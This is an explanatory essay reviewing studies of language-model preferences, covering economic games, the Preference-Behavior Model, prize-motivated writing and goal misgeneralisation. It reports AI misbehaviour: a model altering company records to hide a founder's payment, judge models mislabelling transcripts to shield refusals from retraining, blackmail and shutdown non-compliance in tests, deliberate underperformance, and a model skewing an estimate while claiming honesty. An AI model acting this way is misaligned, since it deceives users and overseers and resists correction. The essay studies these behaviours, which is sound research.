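Another of their scenarios shows misconduct that does follow from the assigned task. A founder closing his start-up asks the agent to help conceal a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in his favour in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. The request explains why a model would tamper with the records, but not why these two models responded so differently. That difference presumably comes from training, but it may reflect how readily each model notices fraud or refuses a user rather than any preference about fraud itself.

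### Labels that depend on their consequences

The clearest evidence in the same study comes from a simpler experiment, where the researchers changed only the consequences of the model's answer. They asked models to label whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an operator's instruction in each of 18 transcripts. Claude had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the correct answer was always that it had not followed the instruction.

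In one version, the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. An accurate label would then help train away the refusals. A second version reversed this, so that the wrong label would train them away. A third version mentioned no consequence. Each model gave 90 judgements per version.

| Wrong labels | Accurate label discourages refusal | Wrong label discourages refusal | No consequence stated |
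|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% | 18.9% |

The judge models gave far more wrong labels when a wrong label would protect the refusals. The transcripts and the assigned task were the same throughout, so neither can explain the increase. The wrong labels given when no consequence was stated seem to have a different cause. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judges usually reinterpreted an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher rule. A stricter definition of compliance prevented most of this reinterpretation and greatly reduced the wrong labels, although several judges then declined to give any label.

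The researchers also offered an explicit option to decline. The Claude models mostly took it, but when accurate labels would discourage refusals, they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases. When accurate labels would instead encourage refusals, they did so in at most 3.3% of cases. A model that only wanted to avoid taking part could have declined every time, so a preference about what future models will do more easily explains the wrong labels.

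The prompt presented the work as part of the judge's own developer's training process, so a Claude model may have shown that preference because it thought Anthropic would really want it to, rather than because it cared about refusals as such. Naming a different developer would help test this. The researchers could also use transcripts where the model refused for a trivial reason, such as a dislike of British spelling. If the judges protected those refusals too, they would be defending refusal in general rather than the values behind it.

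When accurate labels would discourage refusals, models from other developers gave wrong labels much less often, between 1% and 14% of the time. The researchers had selected refusals about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important, so the lower rates don't show that the other models are more honest judges.

### Models that recognise the test

All of these conclusions assume that a model responds to the scenario as if it were real, but many models can detect when it isn't. In the shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it was warned and still failed to comply. A model that treats the warning as part of a puzzle might ignore it but still heed a real one.

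Recognising a test can also make a model behave better, if it infers that it is being graded. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model blackmailed in about 7% of runs. The suppression may have had other effects too, so suppressing unrelated activity of similar strength would be a useful comparison. Still, a model may get a perfect score on a scenario test partly because it recognises the test.

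The effect may therefore go in either direction, so a researcher can't correct for it by assuming that real misconduct would be more or less common than in the test. In the scenario about objectionable research, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are too close, and the runs too few, to tell whether suspicion made a difference.

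Counting how often models say they suspect a test is an imperfect measure, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test, but they point out that this differs from a model recognising that it is being tested itself. A program can likewise sort indoor from outdoor photographs without being able to detect where its own computer is.

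An experimenter can add recognition of the test as a third factor by running each of the four versions with and without obvious signs of a test, for eight versions in all. If the threat of replacement raises misconduct by the same amount with and without these signs, they probably don't explain its effect. If the threat raises misconduct only when the signs are present, the model may be treating the scenario as a puzzle, and its choices would be little evidence of its preferences about replacement. Instead of varying the signs, some researchers fine-tune a model to believe that the scenario is real.

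## Can preferences be separated from errors in decision-making?

A model that mistakes a shutdown message for part of a puzzle can look as if it prefers to keep running. Errors can look like preferences in simple games too. Suppose a model and a partner can each contribute tokens to a common fund that benefits both, and the model contributes nothing. It may be selfish, but it may also have considered only the current round or been wrong about how its partner would respond.

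### Three reasons for giving nothing

Suppose each token costs the giver 0.5 and brings the partner 0.8. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, let *a* be the model's weight on its partner's earnings and 1 − *a* the weight on its own. In a single round, giving a token is worth 0.8*a* − 0.5(1 − *a*), so the model should give only if *a* exceeds 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38.

In a two-round version of the game, the partner copies in round 2 whatever the model gave in round 1. For each token it gives in round 1, the model loses 0.5 and then gains 0.8 in round 2. The partner gains 0.8 and then loses 0.5, so each player ends up 0.3 ahead. A model that plans ahead should therefore give everything in round 1, however selfish it is. Nothing follows round 2, so the choice in that round again depends on whether *a* exceeds 0.38.

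| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, thinks ahead | Gives | Keeps |
| Selfish, thinks only about the current round | Keeps | Keeps |
| Selfish, thinks ahead, expects the partner never to give | Keeps | Keeps |
| Values both players' earnings equally | Gives | Gives |

A model that keeps its tokens in round 1 is therefore short-sighted or wrong about its partner, and not merely selfish. Its choices alone don't show which error it made. Its choice in the last round is better evidence about *a*, because planning no longer matters.

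### Kindness and confusion in people

Economists met this problem long before anyone tested language models. The public goods game that Huynh and colleagues gave to models lowered the cost of contributing and raised the benefit to others at the same time. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the two separately. They had 32 students divide 25 tokens in each of ten one-off games, without telling them what anyone else had done. These are the average contributions in groups of four:

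| | Each other player gains 2 cents per token | Each other player gains 6 cents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Giver loses 3 cents per token | 4.9 tokens | 10.5 tokens |
| Giver loses 1 cent per token | 10.7 tokens | 14.3 tokens |

Under the logistic choice rule, people make a mistake more often when they lose less by it. Errors alone could therefore explain why the students gave more when giving cost them less, but not why they gave more when others gained more, since a selfish player's loss from giving is the same however much others gain. Goeree and colleagues fitted a model with one number for altruism and one for random error, and it reproduced the pattern across all ten games.

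In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban had some players play with three computers instead of people, and told them that the computers' contributions would not depend on what they did. These players still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in groups of people. Houser and Kurzban conclude that confusion accounts for about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game, although a few players may have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy.

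### The Preference-Behavior Model

Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts try to separate preferences from errors in language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026). Their Preference-Behavior Model, or PBM, is a statistical model with two parts. One part is a utility function, and the other describes how a player with that utility function might fall short of maximising it. In slightly simplified notation, the utility function is

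*U* = {*m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*} / 10

*X* is what the player earns over the whole game, *Y* is what its partner earns, and *E* is a score for the environment. *m* is the weight on money, and *a* is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. The player dislikes a gap between the two players' earnings if *q* is positive and likes one if *q* is negative. *v* is the weight on the environment. If *v* is half of *m*, for example, the player would give up half a token to raise the environmental score by one.

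As with other utilities, choices determine only the product of the weights and the precision, so the weights need a fixed scale. Abels and colleagues therefore require *m*, *v* and the size of *q* to add up to 1. This makes the weights relative priorities, so a higher estimate for the environment leaves less for money and equality.

Five further numbers describe how the player decides:

| Parameter | What it does |
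|---|---|
| Precision | Sets how closely choices follow the calculated values, as *β* does in the logistic choice rule |
| Discounting | Reduces the value of what happens in later rounds |
| One-step planning | Gives the probability that the player considers only the current round |
| Repetition | Raises or lowers the odds of choosing the same action as last time |
| Lapses | Gives the probability that the player picks an action completely at random |

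Low precision and lapses produce different kinds of mistakes. In the single-round example, a selfish player with a precision of 10 loses little by giving one token, so it does this about 60% as often as giving nothing. It loses ten times as much by giving ten tokens, and does this less than 1% as often as giving nothing. During a lapse, it is equally likely to give nothing, one token or ten. A few large mistakes among otherwise sensible choices therefore suggest lapses, while many small ones suggest low precision.

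### Fitting both parts together

Abels and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate the weights and the five behavioural numbers together. They start with a prior, which is how plausible they consider each combination of values before seeing any data. For each combination, PBM calculates the probability of every choice the language model made. If the model contributed four tokens and a combination gives that choice a probability of 0.3, the combination's score is multiplied by 0.3. Combining these scores with the prior gives a range of plausible values for each number. If selfishness and short-sightedness explain a set of choices equally well, both ranges stay wide.

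The prior gives equal weight to all permitted sets of preferences but more weight to players who plan ahead and choose precisely. When the choices are ambiguous, PBM therefore tends to attribute them to preferences rather than errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't do without an assumption of this kind.

The experimenters controlled for the language model's beliefs about its partner by telling it the partner's rule. The partner was a simple program that might contribute a fixed amount or copy the language model's last contribution, and the prompt stated which. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer couldn't work out *a* without knowing how likely the model thought the other player was to cooperate. Here the language model and PBM have the same description of the partner, so the researchers don't need to estimate what the language model expects. This works only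 if the language model understands the rule and applies it correctly, because PBM has no parameter for a misread rule.

### Three games and fifteen sets of questions

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, in three games. In each round, both players chose a number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, giving away tokens lowered the giver's own earnings but increased the players' total earnings before any adjustment for unequal returns. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, players took value from a shared stock that could collapse.

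Each game had 500 scenarios, lasting one to five rounds. The researchers ran 100 of them ten times each, to measure how much the choices varied, and the rest once. The scenarios also differed in who started ahead, how much each player earned and how much was at stake for the environment. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harmed the environment, so a player that cared about its partner and one that cared about the environment would make opposite choices.

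In most runs, the prompt also assigned the model preferences. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 preference profiles in ordinary language, such as caring only about one's own earnings or caring about equality and the environment. One profile was caring about nothing in the game, which left 23 with target weights. A separate control condition gave no instructions about what to value.

Finally, every model answered fifteen sets of elicitation questions under every profile and in the control condition. The questions pose one-off choices that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences, such as how to divide tokens between oneself and a passive recipient. Ten of the sets came from earlier research, and the researchers designed the other five. They fitted the same utility function to these answers as to the games, so they could compare the weights directly.

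### Play without assigned preferences

Only the control condition provides direct evidence about learned preferences, because its prompt doesn't specify what the model should care about. The elicitation answers and the games gave very different results in that condition.

| | Elicitation questions | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of concern for the partner (*a*) | About one half | Close to zero |
| Environmental weight (*v*) | High | Much lower, and close to zero for all three models in the resource game |
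| Inequality weight (*q*) | Close to zero | Close to zero |

In the single-round example, a model with *a* at one half would give every token, and one with *a* at zero would give none. To see how much the difference mattered, the researchers used the weights from the elicitation questions to predict the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and their partners earned little.

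Poor planning can't explain this gap, because nothing comes after the last round. Abels and colleagues suggest that isolated questions may bring out different preferences from games in which several aims compete. But the last round of a public goods game with a known partner is itself a choice among eleven divisions of money, much like one of the elicitation questions. So the way the choice is described may matter more than the competing aims. The elicitation questions offered tokens to a recipient who did nothing, while the games involved a partner following a published rule. A model might put less weight on the payoff of a partner that looks like a program, just as people in Houser and Kurzban's experiment gave less to computers. Similarly, some of the environmental questions offered a donation to a non-profit organisation, while the games offered points on an environmental scale with no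 physical meaning.

A model may also infer from a game's tokens and rounds that it is supposed to win, and the low *a* would then reflect that inferred objective. An experimenter could test these explanations by presenting the same eleven divisions once as a game and once as a question, then changing the partner and the wording one at a time.

Another experiment showed a similar lack of transfer. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) measured the social preferences of eight models with six allocation questions. They converted each model's answers to an angle, which is 45° if the model allocates an average of 80 points to each player and 0° if it allocates an average of 80 to itself and 50 to the other. The models then played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of a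 growing pot, which ends the game, or pass the decision to the other player. On average, a model's angle had no detectable relationship with how soon it took the money.

Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Two of the researchers also worked on PBM, so this isn't fully independent support. The angles were also unreliable, changing when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked the model to predict a participant's choice rather than make its own. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when asked to predict. An unstable measurement would predict play poorly even if the model had a stable preference.

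Poor transfer also occurs in people. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games. A dislike of inequality helped predict the group's overall behaviour but was less useful for predicting individuals, whose apparent motives correlated only weakly across games.

### Play with assigned preferences

When the prompt assigned preferences, the estimated weights mostly followed them. The correlation between assigned and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 for the elicitation questions. Across the games, the correlation was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse.

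These correlations owe a lot to the extreme profiles, which are easy to tell apart. Averages for particular targets give a more detailed picture:

| Weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for partner (*a*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Share for partner (*a*) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (*q*) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality (*q*) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
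| Money (*m*) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (*m*) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (*m*) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

In the games, models told to give money a third of the weight behaved almost the same as models told to give it half. Models told to have a moderate liking for inequality showed only about half the liking intended. A learned preference could have counteracted the assigned one, which could also explain the undershooting that Yamin and colleagues found with medical costs. However, models told to care only about inequality reached their target almost exactly.

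The targets are inexact because the prompts contained no numbers and the researchers had to decide what weights the words implied. One profile has equal targets for money and the environment, but its prompt gives environmental consequences "particularly strong consideration". A model that followed those words would miss the target. The estimates can therefore show that a model adopted a prompt's broad priorities, but a small gap between target and estimate isn't good evidence that it failed to follow the prompt.

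The estimates also depend on the game. The profile that valued only the environment should have had *v* = 1. Its average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. The rules of that game may be part of the reason. If the stock is at its maximum of 25 and regrows by 10 each round, the players can extract up to 10 between them without reducing the stock. A model with *v* = 1 has no reason to prefer any of those levels over another, so its choices among them can't be used to estimate *v*.

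Saponara and colleagues also assigned preferences by telling models that they had already given a particular human participant's answers to the allocation questions and must act accordingly. Models assigned more prosocial answers generally passed more often. But in the version of the game where both players got nothing if nobody took the pot, a player that chose at random still matched the human results better than six of the eight models.

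### Predicting new choices

If PBM separates preferences from errors usefully, it should predict choices it wasn't fitted to. Abels and colleagues fitted it to three-quarters of the scenarios in each game and tested it on the rest. It predicted better than a version that kept the preferences at their targets and estimated only the errors. The estimated departures from the assigned preferences therefore weren't just noise, because they helped predict new choices. PBM also predicted better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed the models made almost no errors.

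The harder test was to fit PBM in one game and use it, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The baseline was an ideal player that had the profile's target weights and almost never made a mistake. Three models and six ordered pairs of games gave 18 comparisons. PBM usually predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the ideal player did, including in all six comparisons where the collective-risk dilemma was the game being predicted. It did slightly worse in some others, such as when it was fitted to Muse's choices in the resource game and used to predict the public goods game. Fitting PBM in the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for both other games, perhaps because that dilemma combines a personal cost of contributing, as in the public goods game, with a loss that both players can prevent, as in the resource game.

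In every comparison, PBM also gave higher probabilities than the ideal player to the choices the models made, but this was easy because the ideal player had a precision of 10,000. If one option was worth just 0.01 more than another, the ideal player would choose the worse one with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴³, so a single unexpected choice gave it a very low score. Comparing how often each picked the right action is fairer.

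These results mostly concern assigned preferences, since the averages cover the 23 profiles with targets and leave out the control condition. A model told to care only about the environment should look environmentally minded in every game, because every prompt contains that instruction. The transfer also included the five behavioural numbers along with the weights, so a general habit, such as repeating the last action, could account for some of the success. The evidence about learned preferences across games is weaker. In the control condition, all three models put almost no weight on their partner's earnings in any game, but their environmental weights differed between games.

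### What a good fit leaves open

PBM can predict well even if it separates preferences from errors incorrectly. If the partner again copies the model's last contribution, a selfish model that counts the next round at 70% of its value gives in round 1, and so does a model with *a* = 0.2 that counts it at 50%. Neither gives in round 2. Changing the cost of a token to 0.45 and the benefit to 0.65 would distinguish the two models, since only the selfish one would still give. But it would gain only 0.005 per token by giving, and the other model would lose only 0.015, so random variation could easily hide the difference. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together does not establish a unique separation between them. Testing the method on simulated players with known weights and errors would show how often it recovers the right combination.

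The utility function also has no term for some motives that could affect a language model's choices, such as rewarding a partner that has been generous or doing what the user seems to want. It is linear in money, so a player with no concern for inequality should give either everything or nothing in a single-round public goods game. If a model gives five tokens because half seems a reasonable compromise, PBM has to attribute that to error or a concern for inequality.

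The choice rule may be wrong as well. The logistic rule assumes that if a model chooses A twice as often as B, it will still do so when the experimenter adds a third option, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that the preferences of twelve models in an investment task violated this assumption when the prompts varied. This matters most for the elicitation questions, which offered between two and eleven options but shared a single precision. Some of the difference between elicitation and games could therefore come from the rule rather than the models' preferences.

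Each game had only one description and each profile one wording, so it is unclear how much the estimates depend on the phrasing. A comprehension test would help detect misread rules. Saponara and colleagues gave their models one. Most passed more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.5 9B passed less than 23% of the time. The partners were also simpler than those a model would meet in real use. When a partner can change its mind, researchers have to estimate what the model expects it to do, and a model that wrongly expects nothing in return can look selfish again.

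## Do measured preferences motivate the model?

The utilities in the experiments so far summarise which option a model picks when it has to choose. They don't measure how much effort the model would make to get that option. Someone who would take a mango over a pear may not walk to the shop for a mango. A disposition to choose is a tendency to pick one outcome over another when both are on offer. A motive also leads an agent to do things it otherwise wouldn't, such as working harder or trying again after a failure, because doing so makes the outcome more likely.

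Most of the evidence for learned preferences concerns choices. Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the task it picked, but they too were measuring its choice. If a model that chooses to save elephants is also motivated to save them, it should write a better essay when a good essay would save elephants.

### A prize for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this kind of experiment on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences with forced choices and a Thurstone fit, as Mazeika and colleagues had. In three of the four domains, the outcomes were lives saved, which varied in number and in religion, nationality or animal species. The fourth domain was political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for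 every model and domain.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third, so winning the same essay competition might save 60 people in one prompt and one cockroach in the other.

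Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the prizes. Excluding ties, they chose the text written for the preferred prize in 51.2% of comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred prize. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties. The judges rated the text written for the preferred prize better in roughly 24% of all pairs and worse in 22%.

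### Whether the test could detect an effect

The judges might have been unable to tell good texts from better ones, or the models might have been unable to write better ones. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

| First text compared with second text | First text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize, less preferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
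| Urged to try hard, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful prize, no prize | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

In the effort comparison, both prompts offered to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, but only one ended with an appeal for the model's best work. The appeal reliably improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations. Its average effect was 26.8 points above chance, while the upper end of the interval for the preferred prize was only 3.6 points above chance. Any effect of preferences on quality was probably less than a seventh as large as the appeal's.

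The length of the texts shows the same difference. The appeal made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the essays 17 words longer, while the preferred prize lengthened both by less than two words. The judges tended to favour longer texts, so some of the wins may reflect length more than quality. But a motivated model could also have written more, and the prize had almost no effect on length.

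Telling a model to try hard or to act as a world-class essayist is an instruction, so these comparisons show that the models could improve and that the judges would notice, but not that any prize could cause the improvement. Only the comparison with harmful prizes tests the prize itself. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and excluded any refusals. The remaining texts were worse than those written for no prize, especially the grant abstracts, which won 29.9% of the time. The models evidently took the prize into account, but the weaker writing could be a milder form of refusal, in which a habit of caution produces a shorter and weaker text without any weighing of outcomes.

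### Why the models might not have tried harder

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't believe a sponsor will save 60 lives in return for an essay. The harmful prizes are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because they affected the writing even though they were part of the same implausible competition. But a model needs less belief to hold back than to try harder. It might hold back because of a small chance that the harm is real, or merely because of the topic.

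The prompts may also have discouraged the models from thinking about the prize, because they told the models not to mention the competition or the funding and, for most tasks, to "focus solely" on the subject. An experimenter could test both explanations by removing that wording, making real donations that depend on the model's work, and giving the model records of earlier payments to check.

Zhou and Ackerman can rule out another explanation, that the models were already working at the limit of their ability. Texts written for preferred prizes won only 48.6% of the time against the ordinary texts from the effort comparison, which the models had easily improved on when urged to. But a model may still have a usual standard of work, learned in training, that it raises when the user asks for more but not when the prize is better.

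Suppose extra care raises a motivated agent's chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points but lowers its utility by 0.3 units. The extra care is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than 3, so the agent works harder for a prize worth 5 than for one worth 1. If extra care doesn't lower its utility, the agent takes as much as it can for both prizes, and its effort doesn't differ between them. This could happen even with prizes from the bottom third of a ranking, because the zero point of fitted utilities is arbitrary. A model may rank saving a cockroach very low and still prefer it to nothing.

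The models did badly on purpose when the prize was harmful, much as an agent with no aversion to effort would. But they improved a great deal when urged to try harder, whereas such an agent would have had nothing left to add. Such an agent would also do better work for any welcome prize than for none, yet the quality of the models' work showed no reliable upward trend when the researchers compared prizes of increasing utility with no prize.

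Small prizes probably don't explain the lack of an effect either, since some prizes were a promise to save 1,000 people. For each extra unit of difference in utility between two prizes, the odds that the preferred one won were multiplied by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. At the top of that interval, the odds would grow by about two-thirds between the smallest and largest differences in the study, so extreme prizes could still have an effect. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not produce an effect either.

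Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences guide choices but don't act as incentives. This is the best explanation of their results, at least for these models and tasks. A model choosing between "A" and "B" is being asked about the outcomes themselves, whereas an essay task mentions the outcome only as background, which training may never have connected to the quality of the model's writing. The researchers also found no reliable benefit on standard tests. On one set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered preferred prizes, 59.5% when offered less preferred ones and 57.3% when offered none. These results are weaker evidence, because the researchers don't report any instruction that raised scores on such tests.

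### Advice, refusals and test scores

In an earlier study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how five unnamed models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. Rankings from pairwise choices closely matched those the models gave when asked to list recipients in order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then tested, in separate conversations, whether these preferences predicted what the models did for a user.

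| Behaviour | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to choose | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Slightly higher for preferred recipients in two models, lower in one, no relationship in two |
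| Success on tasks with software tools | No significant effect in any model |

The advice follows the preferences so closely partly because asking which charity the user should support differs little from asking which one the model prefers, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. This still matters to users, who may receive the model's ranking without having asked for it.

Refusals are a different kind of behaviour, so they are better evidence that the preferences carry over. But controversy around a recipient could cause both its low ranking and the model's caution, without either causing the other.

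The reading questions most closely resemble the writing competition. The prompt stated that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. In one of the two models that did better for preferred recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Refusals were also inconsistent across models. One model refused more often when a disliked recipient would benefit, another refused more often for preferred recipients, and two never refused.

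The null result for tool use is much less informative. Slama and colleagues compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, with five attempts per task. This gives 400 attempts per group on the 16 cybersecurity tasks. Even if all the attempts were independent, the margin of error at a success rate near 50% would be about 7 points, far too wide to detect an effect as small as the one on reading questions. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed small effects.

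They offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Developers train models strongly to be helpful, which may suppress the influence of preferences when a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations from the training data that produce consistent rankings but have little effect on other behaviour. If the first explanation is right, preferences could have more influence where the pressure to be helpful is weaker. Testing versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

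### Stated values and described actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked whether models choose actions that fit the values they endorse. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in every pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health or religion. The models then chose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. In one case, GPT-4o mini rejected the value of social power when asked about health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it.

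On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.564 for agreement between values and actions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.179. These scores make the gap between values and actions look larger than it is. GPT-4o mini's stated values and chosen actions conflicted in only 15.5% of cases. The measure used, an F1 score, appears to leave out every case where a model endorsed a value and chose the matching action, and these cases made up most of GPT-4o mini's answers.

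The actions were also only descriptions, so a model that picked "I make decisions for my family" didn't have to act on it. The study is good evidence that a model's answers to general and specific questions can conflict, but it doesn't test whether values motivate a model.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that earlier studies of self-reports often measured broad personality traits, which predict particular behaviours poorly even in people. It compares questions about such traits with questions about whether a model intends to do one specific thing. The objection applies more to Shen and colleagues' broad values than to Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, where the prizes came from the same rankings as the measured preferences. But Zhou and Ackerman asked only which outcome a model preferred, when they could also have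 asked how hard it would work for each one.

### Preferences that affect what a model does

The clearest evidence that models' preferences can be linked to their effort comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). In an exploratory experiment, the researchers told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between rating and persistence was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

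With only about 15 recipients per model, the lowest of these correlations could easily be due to chance. Giving up may also reflect caution, since in the published example Claude made three attempts, then stopped to ask the user how to proceed. A model might check with the user sooner when the recipient seems questionable. Still, the experiment used newer models and gave them a more direct way to affect the outcome than winning a competition. Each new attempt is a choice between continuing and stopping, so a disposition that shapes choices could influence persistence without affecting essay quality.

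In another of their experiments, a user asked for an accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run where an estimate of 40 million or less would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

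Repeatedly revising a calculation until it gives the desired result looks more like a motive than a single forced choice does. The experimenters also reversed the threshold rule, so a general tendency to guess high or low can't explain the shift. But the model may have been trying to please the user. In its written reasoning, a Qwen model assumed that the user wanted the donation to go to the good cause.

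Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices correlated with its stated preferences at 0.82, and Gemini's at 0.61. When the researchers supplied a coin-flipping tool, the correlations fell to 0.13 and −0.02. The models could have ignored the coin or flipped it again, but on average they didn't favour the activity they preferred. Their preferences seem to have decided the choice only when they had no other way to make it.

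### What claims about safety and welfare require

Preferences can cause some safety problems just by influencing what a model chooses. A model that favours certain charities can give biased advice without trying any harder to help them, and one that ranks nationalities unequally could do harm if someone asked it to allocate aid. Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their results support this for risks that depend on extra effort, but much of the work AI agents do involves making choices.

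A model can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, only if its performance depends on what it expects to follow. Slama and colleagues treat the influence of preferences on behaviour as a precondition for sandbagging, but they did not test for deliberate underperformance. The weaker texts for harmful prizes resemble sandbagging, although the prompt in that experiment stated the harmful consequence openly. A model that secretly pursued a goal over many steps would need a lasting motive that guided its plans when no prompt mentioned the goal, and none of these experiments tests for such a motive.

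Claims about welfare depend on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when one gets what one wants, these claims also depend on whether choosing one outcome over another is enough to count as wanting it. Someone who thinks wanting also requires a readiness to act can treat Zhou and Ackerman's result as evidence that the models don't want the outcomes they rank highly.

If welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, neither a choice nor a motive is enough for welfare. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that a model that lacks motivation may also lack feelings, because feelings accompany motivated behaviour in people. This inference is weak, because people have strong feelings about football matches they can't influence, and a machine could work towards a goal without feeling anything.

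## Does training give a model the objective it was rewarded for?

Training had probably never connected the prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition with the quality of an essay. It does, however, adjust a model's weights to earn higher marks from a grader. A model trained this way may still not come to value what its developers rewarded, because several objectives can earn the same marks. Even Lu and colleagues' training on a chosen utility function seems to have left GPT-4o with a habit of cooperating first.

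### A coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

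Proofs about reward ambiguity concern an observer who has to infer the reward from behaviour. Here the designers wrote the reward themselves and still didn't know what the agent had learned from it. As long as the coin stays on the right, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one during training. Moving the coin to the left tells them apart, because the coin-seeking agent goes left while the other still runs right.

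Moving the coin during training also helps, but only if the designers do it often enough. If the coin is somewhere else in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right still collects 99% of the coins, so changing that habit would add little reward. If the coin is somewhere else in half the levels, the agent misses out on half the reward.

### When the grader takes the place of the coin

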